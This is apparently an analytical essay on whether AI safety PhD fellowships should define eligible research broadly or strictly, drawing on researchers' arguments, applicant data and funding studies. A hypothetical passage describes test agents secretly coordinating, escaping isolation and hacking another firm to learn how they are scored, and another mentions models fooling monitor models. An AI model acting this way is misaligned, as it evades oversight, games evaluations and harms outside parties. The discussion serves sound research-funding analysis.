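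Christiano and Critch disagree about which catastrophe is likely. Christiano argues for alignment because very competent AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, and developers can reduce that risk directly if they can control what their systems are trying to do. Firms and governments can then use aligned AI too, and systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Critch assigns more of the probability of disaster to problems other than systems pursuing the wrong objective for their users. He thinks that giving everyone a powerful and obedient assistant might only speed up an unhealthy society. Systems also have to fit into society, so people other than the user must be able to see that they are fair and beneficial. Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of the size of different risks. If so, more research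 on robustness or fairness wouldn't resolve the dispute, and a funder has to form its own view of those risks.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended robustness on Critch's own terms. He wrote that most governance demands will require companies to give their systems some property that ordinary language describes only vaguely, such as fairness. Developers have to work out which behaviour has the property, then train the system to behave that way, which is close to preference learning. They also have to make sure it does so in all situations, which takes robustness. Shah expected this combination to work within the next decade for demands such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

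On this view the two borderline fields depend on each other. A fairness researcher can define a rule for fair lending, but the rule is of limited use if the lending system becomes unfair as soon as the economy changes. Anyone persuaded by Critch's argument about governance therefore has a reason to rate robustness well above 1/10. Shah's argument doesn't answer the objection that companies would pay for robustness anyway. But companies might pay to make a system reliably profitable and neglect the properties that only a regulator asks for.

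### Hendrycks on robustness and spillovers

Open Philanthropy suggested reliability research because an unreliable system might learn the wrong objective, a reason that had little to do with regulation. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author put more emphasis on attack, arguing in the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety* that anything optimising hard against an AI system can find weaknesses in it and cause egregious mistakes. For example, if a company uses one model to check another's plans, and the planning model can find plans that fool the checker, the check may give people false confidence.

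They also argue that robustness doesn't come automatically as models improve. A model can become more accurate on familiar data and remain easy to fool. When they wrote, no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits, and Tesla hadn't made its cars robust despite having petabytes of driving data. This evidence predates today's models, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is now. The Tesla example also fits Critch's view quite well, because a company was spending heavily on robustness without charitable funding. But heavy spending doesn't guarantee success, and a doctoral student might contribute an idea that a company wouldn't get from more driving data.

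Hendrycks and Critch disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Critch gives 1/10 to robustness to changed conditions, which companies have an obvious commercial incentive to improve, while much of Hendrycks's case concerns deliberate attacks. A funder could accept both arguments and support a student who studies how an AI system might fool its monitor, while leaving research on how self-driving cars cope with snow to carmakers.

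For each area, Hendrycks and his co-author ask how much general progress in AI would help with the safety problem, and how much work on the safety problem would help general progress. They call the second effect a *capabilities externality* and want it to be minimal in any area that attracts many researchers. Their treatment of honesty shows how the choice of thesis can affect this externality. A truthful model's statements have to be correct, so research on truthfulness tends to improve a model's general accuracy. Honesty only requires that the statements match the model's internal representations, even if those are wrong, so a thesis on honesty is less likely to make the model more capable.

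Hendrycks and his co-author are wary of learning people's preferences about particular tasks, such as which summary of a book is better, because people prefer smarter models. Critch also gives preference learning a low score, though he worries more about advertising and early deployment. Hendrycks and his co-author would rather researchers taught systems about enduring values such as wellbeing and impartiality. This work involves moral philosophy, and many technical researchers would class it as ethics.

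The list's history is also relevant to how funders word their rules. Hendrycks and three colleagues had already described many of the same problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a paper for an academic audience. He and his co-author say they saved a full discussion of existential risk for the later post because much of that audience wouldn't have been receptive to it. Two students could do identical work after choosing their thesis topics, one from the paper and the other from the post, but the student who used the post would have a much better idea of what to write on FLI's application.

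### Christiano's distinction between alignment and its uses

Christiano's 2022 essay separates the technical problem of intent alignment (getting a system to try to do what its designer wants) from how companies use its solutions. He works on the problem mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10–20%. Existing systems can't take over the world, but they do things their designers didn't want, so researchers can test methods on them. He is particularly interested in training systems to be honest, which may become harder and more important once people can no longer check their claims.

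This much supports a fairly broad rule, since a thesis about today's chatbots could well help with later systems. Christiano worries that if companies use alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, people who dislike the chatbots may turn against alignment itself. He wants the public to be able to disagree about what a chatbot should say and still agree that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. One commenter agreed with him but found the title misleading because it seemed to imply that alignment has nothing to do with present problems, which Christiano's own examples contradict.

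Casper's essay was a reply to Christiano. He agreed about the risk of a backlash, but thought that people concerned with extinction were creating a bigger one by dismissing researchers who work on present harms, who ought to be their allies, especially in arguments about regulation. He added that laws against discriminatory AI would define harms and establish methods of redress, and that the bureaucracy that came with them might later obstruct the release of dangerous systems. Critch had expressed a similar hope in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which notes that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics that could lead to fruitful collaborations.

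A commenter under Casper's essay argued against such alliances, saying that the people building AI regard many critics of present harms as annoying scolds, and that researchers concerned with extinction would have more influence if they kept their distance from such critics. Both Casper and the commenter offer only personal impressions. Which of them is right may depend on whether a funder hopes to influence legislators or engineers.

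### One field or two

Recent papers make a more general case for a broad definition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that defining AI safety by existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. To see whether the definition was accurate, they searched two academic databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential works, and kept 383 after screening.

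They sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as models that perform badly when some of the data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes theoretical work on whether an agent will let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as the work that keeps aircraft safe.

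Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method makes this result more likely. "Robust" was one of three search terms, so the review was bound to find many robustness papers, though it did exclude those that gave no clear safety motivation. They acknowledge that they left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review gives good evidence that many researchers do work they consider AI safety without mentioning extinction, but it doesn't measure whether that work makes extinction less likely.

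Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, reach a similar position by philosophical argument. They would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, so work on bias and privacy would belong to the same field as work on catastrophe. This definition is easy to apply and close to what Critch means by AI safety, but a funder with money for eight students would still have to decide which harms to prioritize.

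Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model. About 44.6% of these matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both. They then examined coauthorship among researchers with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group, and that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one group rose to 89.7%.

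Safety and ethics authors are less divided than the 83.1% suggests, because 51.0% of authors with two or more papers had used both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller classify these people as "mixed", but their percentages fit together exactly if the calculation includes only a safety group and an ethics group. Suppose safety authors have 1,000 collaborations. The paper reports that 73.5% of these are with other safety authors, which leaves 265 with ethics authors. The same 265 must be the 31.8% of ethics authors' collaborations that are with safety authors, so ethics authors have about 833 in all, 568 of them with one another. That puts 1,303 of 1,568 collaborations within a group, or 83.1%.

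Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so someone who has used only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has used only ethics keywords. The 265 must therefore involve authors who have used both, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to the side they leaned towards. Sharing papers also automatically makes co-authors' scores more alike. The 83.1% is still evidence that researchers tend to work with people of similar leanings, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of collaborations are between specialists who work only on their own side.

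If so few papers connect the two groups, even a small fellowship could noticeably increase that number by funding students who work in both. A broad rule would make that easier. Whether it would reduce catastrophic risk depends on arguments like Critch's, which can't be tested by counting co-authors.

Funders can accept a broad definition of the field and still run a narrow fund. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated set of funding criteria, Christiano limited one fund to research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that addresses existential risk rather than short-term problems. He expected to support topics outside the usual machine learning research, or people with unusual backgrounds, although he wouldn't reject a project for being too traditional. This policy makes sense if ordinary funders already support the usual topics and few of them support the rest.

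That defence of strict rules is good as long as the other funders exist. A narrow fund may still draw talented students away from work on present harms, even if its money would never have supported that work. Roytburg and Miller describe this as the *distraction argument*, the complaint that speculative risks take talent, money and attention from injuries that people, many in marginalised groups, already suffer. The fund's name also matters. FLI's "AI Existential Safety" makes the purpose of the money clear to students, while a fund that applied the same rule under the name "AI safety" would risk the confusion that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about.

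### A case on the boundary

Some failures would be hard to classify as either present or existential problems. Suppose a company tests the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The company means to keep the agents isolated, but they find a way to exchange messages and get out of the test environment. Together they break into another firm's computers to find out how the test is scored.

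This would be a present problem for the other firm and an ordinary one for computer security researchers. But people worried about extinction also expect much stronger systems to escape isolation, coordinate without permission and focus on how tests are scored. The focus on scoring is close to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking is another of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Critch warned in 2020 that research on cooperation between AI systems might make it easier for them to collude and exclude humans.

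A selector deciding whether to fund a thesis about such a break-in could ask whether the result is likely to hold for more capable agents. That would help more than asking whether the harm is present or future, which can't settle the decision. Repairing the particular flaw that let the agents out would be useful security work, but the next generation of agents might find another. A student who develops a way to detect hidden coordination, and tests it on agents that are trying to avoid detection, would have a good case even under a strict rule. Many projects would fall between these, and a selector would have to judge how far the method was likely to generalise.

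The example supports funding some security research, but it gives no reason to fund work on fairness or on image classifiers that struggle in bad weather. The objection that industry would pay anyway also applies here, because companies have strong reasons to keep their agents contained. A funder would still need to ask what a doctoral student could find out that a company's staff wouldn't.

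## Who applies under each rule, and whether funding changes what they work on

A funder can defend a broad rule even if robustness and fairness research do little to prevent a catastrophe. The funder may care more about a student's whole career than about her first project, and a gifted student who plans a thesis on image classifiers may switch to deceptive AI during her doctorate. A strict rule would have rejected her. This *talent argument* depends on a series of steps, and the change of topic is the most important step but has the weakest evidence.

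### The steps in the talent argument

A broad rule should attract more applicants, since it admits everyone a strict rule admits, plus others. The extra applicants help only if some of them are better than the people a strict rule would have funded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability follows a bell curve and a funder picks the best eight applicants. With 100 applicants, the winners would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With 400 applicants from the same curve, they would average about 2.4, a gain of roughly half a standard deviation. If the selectors' scores correlate with ability at only 0.5, the gain halves, and it disappears if the strongest students would apply under either rule. Ability in machine learning may also be an imperfect guide to ability in safety research.

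The winners then have to meet people who work on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could get to know one another and other researchers with similar interests. A broad rule makes this harder, because newcomers among other newcomers won't hear much about catastrophic risk unless the funder also invites people who study it.

A fellow persuaded by the case still has to change projects, which usually means convincing an advisor. Bringing her own money helps, but the advisor must also want to supervise the new work. This can be a problem even for a strict funder. One sceptic, who knew about a dozen of the professors in FLI's network, some only slightly, guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory research, but admitted that this could be wrong.

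Finally, the fellow may influence her advisor and the other students in the group. This could be the largest gain, since a professor supervises many students over a career. It is more likely under a broad rule, because a fellow selected under a strict rule has often chosen an advisor who already works on safety. But the fellow must first have moved toward safety research herself.

### How many people applied

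Open Philanthropy published the size of its applicant pool for four of its five classes. Three of the figures are minimums, so the acceptance rates for those years are upper limits.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | At most 3.9% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | At most 4.6% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | At most 2.6% | Open Philanthropy |
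| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | 1.0% or 1.3% | Open Philanthropy |

There were probably five fellows in 2021, but the number is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's announcement gives it as four and profiles five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, counts five and gives a correspondingly higher cost, about $1.3 million instead of $1 million.

These rates are very low, so the funder had plenty of people to choose from, but that doesn't show that anyone changed what they worked on. The award paid well and was open to students who already had funding, so even a student with no interest in catastrophic risks had good reason to apply. OpenAI had more than 700 applicants for eight places on a programme that taught software developers machine learning, an acceptance rate of about 1.1% (OpenAI, 2018). The chance to enter a booming field attracted those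 applicants, and it may have attracted some of Open Philanthropy's too.

The pool also roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020, although Open Philanthropy announced the same four selection criteria in both years. Better publicity or the growth of machine learning could explain the increase. To learn whether the broad rule was reaching new people, Open Philanthropy would have needed to know what applicants planned to study before they heard of the fellowship. A count of FLI's applicants wouldn't show this either. If FLI had 100 applicants and a broad programme had 400, and 80 in each pool were already committed to safety, FLI would have 20 potential converts and the broad programme would have 320. The broad programme would still have to identify which of them were likely to convert.

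### Whether talk of extinction puts people off

Supporters of a broad rule sometimes argue that mainstream students won't apply to a fellowship that talks about extinction. Hendrycks, himself an Open Philanthropy fellow, had a similar worry about the academic readers of his 2021 paper, and he was in a good position to know because he published in both the mainstream and safety communities. But students have more reason than those readers to keep reading something they find off-putting, because ignoring a fellowship notice means giving up a chance at five years' funding.

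Open Philanthropy made its application page more explicit about catastrophic risk in 2021 or later. If the new wording deterred people, applications for the last class, in 2022, should have fallen. But when Open Philanthropy described how it chose that class, it left out the number of applicants, which it had given in earlier years. A funder could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning comparable departments to receive one of two versions of a notice and counting the applications from each group.

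Even a large drop in applications wouldn't settle how much a strict rule loses. The students put off by the word "extinction" may be the ones least likely to take up the subject later, in which case the rule loses very little. The loss is serious only if many of them would have become interested after meeting a few sensible people who worked on it. Both kinds of student surely exist, but nobody can tell from the size of the drop how many there are of each.

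### An argument over scholarships in 2019

In a short online discussion that began on November 19, 2019, an anonymous author proposed instead to fund doctoral students who already wanted to work on AI safety, with up to three new scholarships a year. Open Philanthropy had by then chosen two classes of fellows, 15 people in all. The author argued that funders were already supporting master's students and independent researchers in the field, and that doctoral students needed less supervision, produced more academically respectable work and were more likely to stay. They could also use the money to negotiate for a better supervisor and more freedom.

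The author considered the risk that students without funding would be weaker than those with it, and suggested that a funder could avoid this by requiring a place at one of the ten best universities. Evaluating about 100 applications a year would take little time compared with the research three students could do in five years.

An Open Philanthropy employee who worked on its technical AI grants replied that the author had misunderstood the existing fellowship, and that its fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. Because she knew the programme, her reply is unusually direct evidence of whom the broad rule selected. It fits the talent argument, which depends on fellows not already being in the field, but it doesn't show whether they entered the field later. She also said that she was not setting out the funder's whole case for the programme. The author accepted the correction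 and concluded that the justification for the fellowship must be quite different from the one for funding safety students.

Another commenter suggested a possible justification, guessing as an outsider that the fellowship "might be mostly trying to buy prestige for safety". If so, the fellowship could succeed without any fellow changing topic, as long as it made safety look respectable to other people.

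The same commenter doubted that good candidates often lacked funding, and thought that even a student with her own money usually had to work on something that excited her supervisor. The author answered that students could choose supervisors already interested in safety, and that the question was how useful it would be to fund the few who lacked money. Another participant thought existing funds would probably support a handful of such students if they asked.

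Because research assistantships are so common, good candidates may rarely lack funding, but they may still lack funding they can use to study catastrophic risk. The participants in the discussion weren't sure how common this was, and people at Open Philanthropy later wondered too. Two weeks into a job on its technical AI safety team, Nadeau listed things he had wanted to know beforehand, including whether doctoral students in AI could already get unrestricted funding, at least at prestigious universities.

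Open Philanthropy had supported committed students separately. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships* includes a copy of Open Philanthropy's grant text, which describes a 2018 recommendation of about $159,000 over two years for the degrees of two "value-aligned and qualified" early-career researchers. "Value-aligned" here means sharing the funder's aims. A funder can evidently run a broad fellowship for newcomers and also fund a few people it already trusts to work on the problem.

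### What it costs to change a researcher's direction

The best evidence on whether earmarked money redirects scientists comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls for proposals to estimate how much money scientists must expect to receive before they will change what they study. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to a call's objectives, then looked at who applied. If scientists pass up money for unfamiliar topics but apply for similar sums on familiar ones, the difference suggests roughly how much extra money they would need to switch.

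According to Myers (2019), *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a scientist would want to expect roughly $4 million before changing research direction by 30%. As an example of a change that size, ACSH, an American science advocacy group, describes a vaccine developer who switches to another virus but keeps the same research animal and approach. The working-paper abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a similarly modest change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds.

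Whether scientists applied depended much more on how close their work was to the call than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a call had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. The call had little effect on whether scientists at the 80th percentile applied, even though their work was closer to the topic than that of four-fifths of their colleagues.

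Myers also examined whether funding changed what the winners did. Comparing winners directly with losers would be misleading because they usually differ in quality. But at the NIH, scientific panels judge proposals by field, while institutes organised around diseases fund them. This let Myers compare proposals of similar quality whose chances of success differed because of the institutes' budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

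This makes it plausible that a strict fellowship mainly attracts students who were already close to the subject. It is also good evidence that a grant for a specified topic can produce work on that topic that wouldn't otherwise exist, at least for a while. A five-year fellowship might affect a student's work only while it lasts. That would satisfy a funder who wants particular problems solved but disappoint one who hopes to redirect a career.

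The price applies much less well to doctoral students. Four million dollars is about 14 times what Open Philanthropy spent on each fellow in 2019, but NIH applicants are established scientists with laboratories, staff and reputations in a specialty. A first-year doctoral student has few of these to give up, so she should be far cheaper to redirect. The fading may not carry over either. If specialists find it hard to leave their subject, a student who specialises in safety during her doctorate will later find it hard to leave safety, which would help the funder keep her in the field.

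A bigger difficulty in applying Myers's results to a broad rule is that he measured the effect of payment, not persuasion. The NIH paid scientists to work on a topic it had chosen, which is roughly what FLI does. Open Philanthropy paid fellows regardless of what they studied and hoped that conversation and reflection would lead them to safety research. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the grants' extra cost. This gives little support to the assumption that a narrower call must attract weaker applicants.

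Other research on grants mostly suggests that funding is a poor way to move people between subjects. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites three studies, including Myers's, in which targeted funding temporarily drew researchers away from their familiar areas. It warns that such shifts could make their research less influential, and agrees with an earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that the size of a grant affects whether researchers choose new directions or expand existing projects, so a funder may influence how adventurous they are without naming a topic.

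Project descriptions may also change more than the research does. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares health programmes in the European Union and at the NIH, and finds that funders' strategies changed the funded projects more than they changed the resulting publications. *Science under Threat?* (2026) finds signs that economists exposed to federal funding dropped environmental terms the US government had flagged but kept studying the environment, though the estimates are imprecise.

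### Paying for the change itself

Myers noted that almost no major science funder pays researchers simply to change focus, but small AI safety funders sometimes do. EA Funds (2019), for example, gave a researcher $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's 2019 class cost nearly seven times as much per student. If a funder wants researchers to change topic, a year's grant to someone who has already decided to switch looks like good value, although it doesn't help find people who haven't yet considered switching.

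Short programmes can reach some of those people. AI Safety Camp is a programme in which newcomers work on a safety project. In a comment quoted under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for the programme, a former participant who later joined the research organisation Apollo wrote that there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp. The participant also believed that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one. This is encouraging, but people who sign up for a safety camp are already curious about safety, and a talented robustness student who applies for a well-paid fellowship may not be.

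Newcomers may also leave the field. Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) describes a grant to a programme for people with strong interdisciplinary backgrounds, many of whom had little experience of AI safety. The fund worried that they might not continue with safety work, but made the grant anyway, partly to find out how many would. This is a sensible reason to try a broad rule for a few years, provided that the funder later checks how many stayed.

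### Prestige

Research on scientific prizes gives some indirect support to the suggestion that Open Philanthropy was buying prestige. A study led by Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University compared topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. The prize-winning topics gained 37% more new entrants and retained 55% more scientists, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*. A news feature from the American Physical Society reports that fields with a prize grew 40% faster and that the team allowed for the possibility that growing fields attract prizes. It also quotes a physicist who heard from more potential students after winning a prize.

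A fellowship for students is much less visible than a prize for an established scientist, and people also have to associate its prestige with the right subject. If a broad programme funds a brilliant student who works on faster model training, her colleagues may conclude that faster training is worth studying. Unless she tells them, or the award's name and reputation make it obvious, they won't learn that clever people care about catastrophic risk. A strict award is more clearly linked to that concern, but it may impress fewer people if they don't think its winners are among the best students in the department.

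### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict funder and a broad funder each make ten awards at the same cost. Nine of the strict funder's fellows do research aimed at catastrophic risk, but seven of them would have done it without the award, so the funder has gained two researchers. Only four of the broad funder's fellows do such research, but on average 1.5 of them would have done it anyway, so that funder has gained 2.5. The broad rule adds more researchers in this example, even though a comparison of thesis topics would favor the strict rule by nine to four.

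Which rule adds more researchers depends on how many students in the broad class change direction because of the award. That class contains an average of 8.5 people who weren't going to work on catastrophic risk, and the award leads 2.5 of them (29%) to do so. The strict rule gains two researchers, so the rules would tie if the rate were about 24%.

About 29% of the newcomers would change projects if 80% had serious contact with safety researchers, 60% of those found the case persuasive, and 60% of the persuaded managed to switch. If only 60% had serious contact, the share would fall to 22% and the strict rule would be the better choice. A few more well-planned gatherings could therefore matter more than the wording of the rule.

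Researchers gained under the two rules may not be equally valuable. Defenders of a broad rule expect the researchers it gains to be exceptionally able, while critics expect them to come to safety research late and give it only part of their attention. If each researcher gained under the broad rule is *w* times as valuable as one gained under the strict rule, the two rules produce equal value when 8.5 × *c* × *w* equals two.

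| Value of a broad convert relative to a strict one (*w*) | Conversion rate at which the rules tie |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 29% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 12% |

If the best researchers are worth several ordinary ones, a broad funder can fail with most of its fellows and still succeed overall. But if its converts are worth four-fifths as much as the strict funder's, the original 29% is barely enough.

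The seven committed strict fellows should count for something, though the comparison so far has given them no value because they would have worked on safety anyway. In the 2019 discussion, even the commenter who doubted that students needed the money thought it might free up their time, for instance by letting them live closer to work. If an award increases a committed student's useful research by a fraction *t*, then with equal weights the strict rule is worth 2 + 7*t* and the broad rule 2.5 + 1.5*t*. They tie when *t* is about 9%.

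A 9% increase is small. If a student spends ten hours of a 50-hour week teaching and the other 40 on research, an award that replaced the teaching would give her 25% more research time. The average increase would reach 9% if just over a third of the committed students in each class would otherwise have taught that much. A student who would otherwise have held another fellowship might gain almost nothing. If each safety researcher in the broad class is worth 1.5 times as much as one in the strict class, *t* has to reach about 37% for the strict rule to match the broad one.

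The example also leaves out the six broad fellows who never work on catastrophic risk. Some of them may make AI systems more capable, which many safety funders would regard as harmful. The broad rule adds to that harm only if the award lets them do more of this research than they would have done on a professor's grant.

The least certain number is probably how many of the strict funder's fellows would have done safety research anyway. If it is six instead of seven, the strict funder gains three researchers, more than the broad funder does, even without counting freed time. FLI tries to lower this number by requiring that current doctoral students otherwise lack funding for existential safety research. Open Philanthropy could estimate its own effect by comparing its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, much as Myers compared winners with losers. With only about 40 fellows across five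 classes, this comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a gain of two or three people in ten.

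## How selectors judge applications and what binds fellows afterwards

Selectors can't observe what a student would do without an award, or what she will care about in four years. They have a short statement, a CV and some letters, often from people who want her to get the award. Two programmes can agree that a thesis is in scope and still choose different students because they ask for different evidence.

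### What applicants send and who reads it

Open Philanthropy asked applicants for a two-page personal research statement (excluding references), a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. The statement had to describe the topics that interested the student, explain why she cared about them, and relate the work to catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements with a few outside advisers who were machine learning researchers. The funder told applicants that its staff readers knew the broad technical outlines of the field but weren't experts in any specific discipline.

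An applicant therefore had to write for both staff and outside researchers. Staff might not have followed two dense pages about one algorithm, but the outside researchers would have had little to assess if the applicant wrote only about extinction. Open Philanthropy still encouraged technical detail, because a word like "interpretability" or "generalization" can mean different things to different researchers. Readers could tell what a student meant if she described the exact problem, or experiments she had run or planned.

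FLI also wanted evidence from the prospective supervisor. A critic quoted its terms in a discussion under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues (2024), a report on hiring in the field. As quoted, the terms made the money conditional on admission to a PhD programme, work in AI existential safety, and an advisor who could confirm to FLI that they would support that work. They also required "a technical specification of the proposed research". The advisor's confirmation helps FLI avoid funding a student whose professor won't supervise the project.

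One of FLI's reviewers described the applications in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential*, a short post thanking the organisation. The reviewer found most of the applications they read outstanding, and most came from a handful of universities. They concluded that FLI could probably expand the programme without lowering its standards. The reviewer read only some of the applications, but if those were typical, academic quality did little to separate the best applicants, and reviewers had to rely more on fit with the definition. Students from the same few universities may also have shared advisors and reading groups, and learned to describe safety in the same way.

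CVs are better evidence for some kinds of researcher than for others. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* draws on 31 interviews that the training programme MATS conducted with people in the field in 2024. It distinguishes *iterators*, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, from *connectors*, who develop new ideas that link theory with experiments. It claims that selectors can identify iterators from CVs and timed coding tests, but that nobody has a formula for identifying connectors. One commenter objected that even the claim about iterators was too strong, because two good papers can take very different amounts of work and some researchers build careers by getting their names on as many papers as possible. Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report, largely agreed. A list of publications is probably even less useful to a funder looking for someone to invent a new approach to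 deception in AI systems.

### Reading motives from a statement

Open Philanthropy judged students partly on their motives, but applicants knew it was the funder. It had published its concerns, its preferred topics and the reasons for them, so a capable student could use this material to write two convincing pages in a weekend, whatever their actual motives.

Honest applicants can also look bad. A student who cares a great deal about the risk may write something vague because she has read little about it. Another may know the arguments well after two years in a campus safety group, but mainly want to work on an interesting problem with her friends. Someone who admits to doubts may be reasoning more carefully than either, though a hurried reader might count the doubts against her. Many 22-year-olds also don't know their own motives well enough to report them accurately.

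A funder can respond by judging applications more harshly, but it will then also reject more of the applicants who are committed to reducing catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 200 applicants are committed. A lenient reader passes 80% of them and 20% of the other 160, which gives 32 of each, so half of those who pass are committed. A harsh reader passes 50% of the committed applicants and 5% of the others, which gives 20 and 8. Now 71% of those who pass are committed, but half of the committed applicants have been rejected.

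| Method | Committed applicants passed | Others passed | Share committed | Committed applicants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reading | 32 | 32 | 50% | 8 |
| Severe reading | 20 | 8 | 71% | 20 |
| Lenient reading, then equally informative independent letters | About 26 | About 6 | 80% | About 14 |

If the funder chose its eight fellows at random from the applicants who passed, it would expect about four committed fellows after the lenient reading and nearly six after the severe one. Losing 20 committed applicants still matters if the severe reader tends to reject a particular kind of committed student, such as one with an unfamiliar idea or one from a university where nobody discusses these risks.

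Severe reading also works badly once applicants learn what the reader wants. If coaching raises the pass rate of uncommitted applicants from 5% to 15%, the severe reader passes 24 of them alongside the same 20 committed applicants. The committed share of those who pass falls to 45%, lower than the lenient reader achieved before the coaching, and the severe reader still rejects half of the committed applicants.

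The last row of the table shows why adding a second source of evidence can be better than reading the first more harshly. The funder reads both the statement and the letters leniently, and each reading passes 80% of the committed applicants and 20% of the others. Together, the two readings keep more committed applicants than the severe reading does and admit fewer of the others. This only works if the letters contain independent information. A professor who has read the student's statement, and whose group will benefit from the award, may just repeat what it says.

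A funder can also improve the pool before anyone starts reading by saying plainly what the money is for. If the strict wording attracts the same 40 committed students but only 40 others, the lenient reader passes 32 of the committed students and 8 of the others, so 80% of those passed are committed. A broad funder may not mind a lower figure, since it hopes to persuade some of the uncommitted students later. But it needs to know which ones it can persuade, and a statement probably shows that even less well than it shows commitment.

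### The objection from exploratory theory

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the critic who quoted FLI's terms, formerly worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical research. He wanted funders to support promising newcomers for about three years, with little evaluation, while they thought about the central problems from scratch. He also doubted that many professors in FLI's network would happily supervise such a student.

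He called the advisor's confirmation "extremely reasonable (even necessary)" but also a major problem. As he understood it, academics have an incentive to be dishonest about their interests if it brings in funding for their projects or students. A professor can promise to support work on existential safety and then steer the student towards whatever the next conference will accept. The student may not discover this until she has moved across the country to join the group.

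He objected to the technical specification for a different reason. He argued that funders who want a new approach are asking for something nobody can yet specify. A student who wants to compare five known methods for detecting deception can list her models, datasets and measurements, but a student who suspects that researchers have the wrong concept of deception can't, because finding a better concept is the project. If selectors score both applications on precision, the first student will usually win.

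*Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* gives some support to his worry. Funders of independent researchers told its interviewers that they had plenty of talented applicants, but would rather see more proposals in a few established directions than many speculative ones. These funders may not have been choosing doctoral fellows, but a student who had heard about this preference would have good reason to propose something familiar.

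Kidd replied that Benson-Tilsen's plan sounded much like funding more exploratory PhDs in AI safety. A doctorate can give a student three to five years of support, enough to try more than one risky idea if the advisor doesn't interfere much. Kidd thought guaranteed funding like FLI's makes it less likely that someone will steer the research too closely. Students who worry about drifting towards their department's priorities could work from one of the AI safety offices in cities such as Berkeley, Boston and London.

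Kidd also doubted that giving money with no questions asked would be the right policy, even if he had much more to give. Young researchers might lack mentors and ways to find out whether their ideas were any good, and some would need access to the most advanced models. A theorist working alone can spend two years on a definition that an experienced colleague would have rejected in an afternoon. But feedback from a mentor who shares the assumptions a student is trying to escape will push her back towards them. Benson-Tilsen thought an exploratory PhD would suit only people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their advisor.

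Another participant, who mostly agreed with Benson-Tilsen, looked through FLI's list of professors. He could recommend three or four for this kind of work, provided they agreed up front to exploratory aims and to little or no pressure to publish. About ten more seemed possible but probably not great. He thought the arrangement made much more sense if a funder wanted steady progress on existing approaches.

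The disagreement depends partly on how much one expects from current research. Benson-Tilsen said he saw little hope in nearly all of it, so a procedure that favours established methods looks very bad to him. A funder who expects useful results from experiments on today's models loses less by using it. That funder could still set aside one place a year for a student without a specification, and ask the student's advisor what would happen if the student published nothing for 18 months. The funder would learn more from the answer than from a general promise of support.

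### Asking for a path to lower risk

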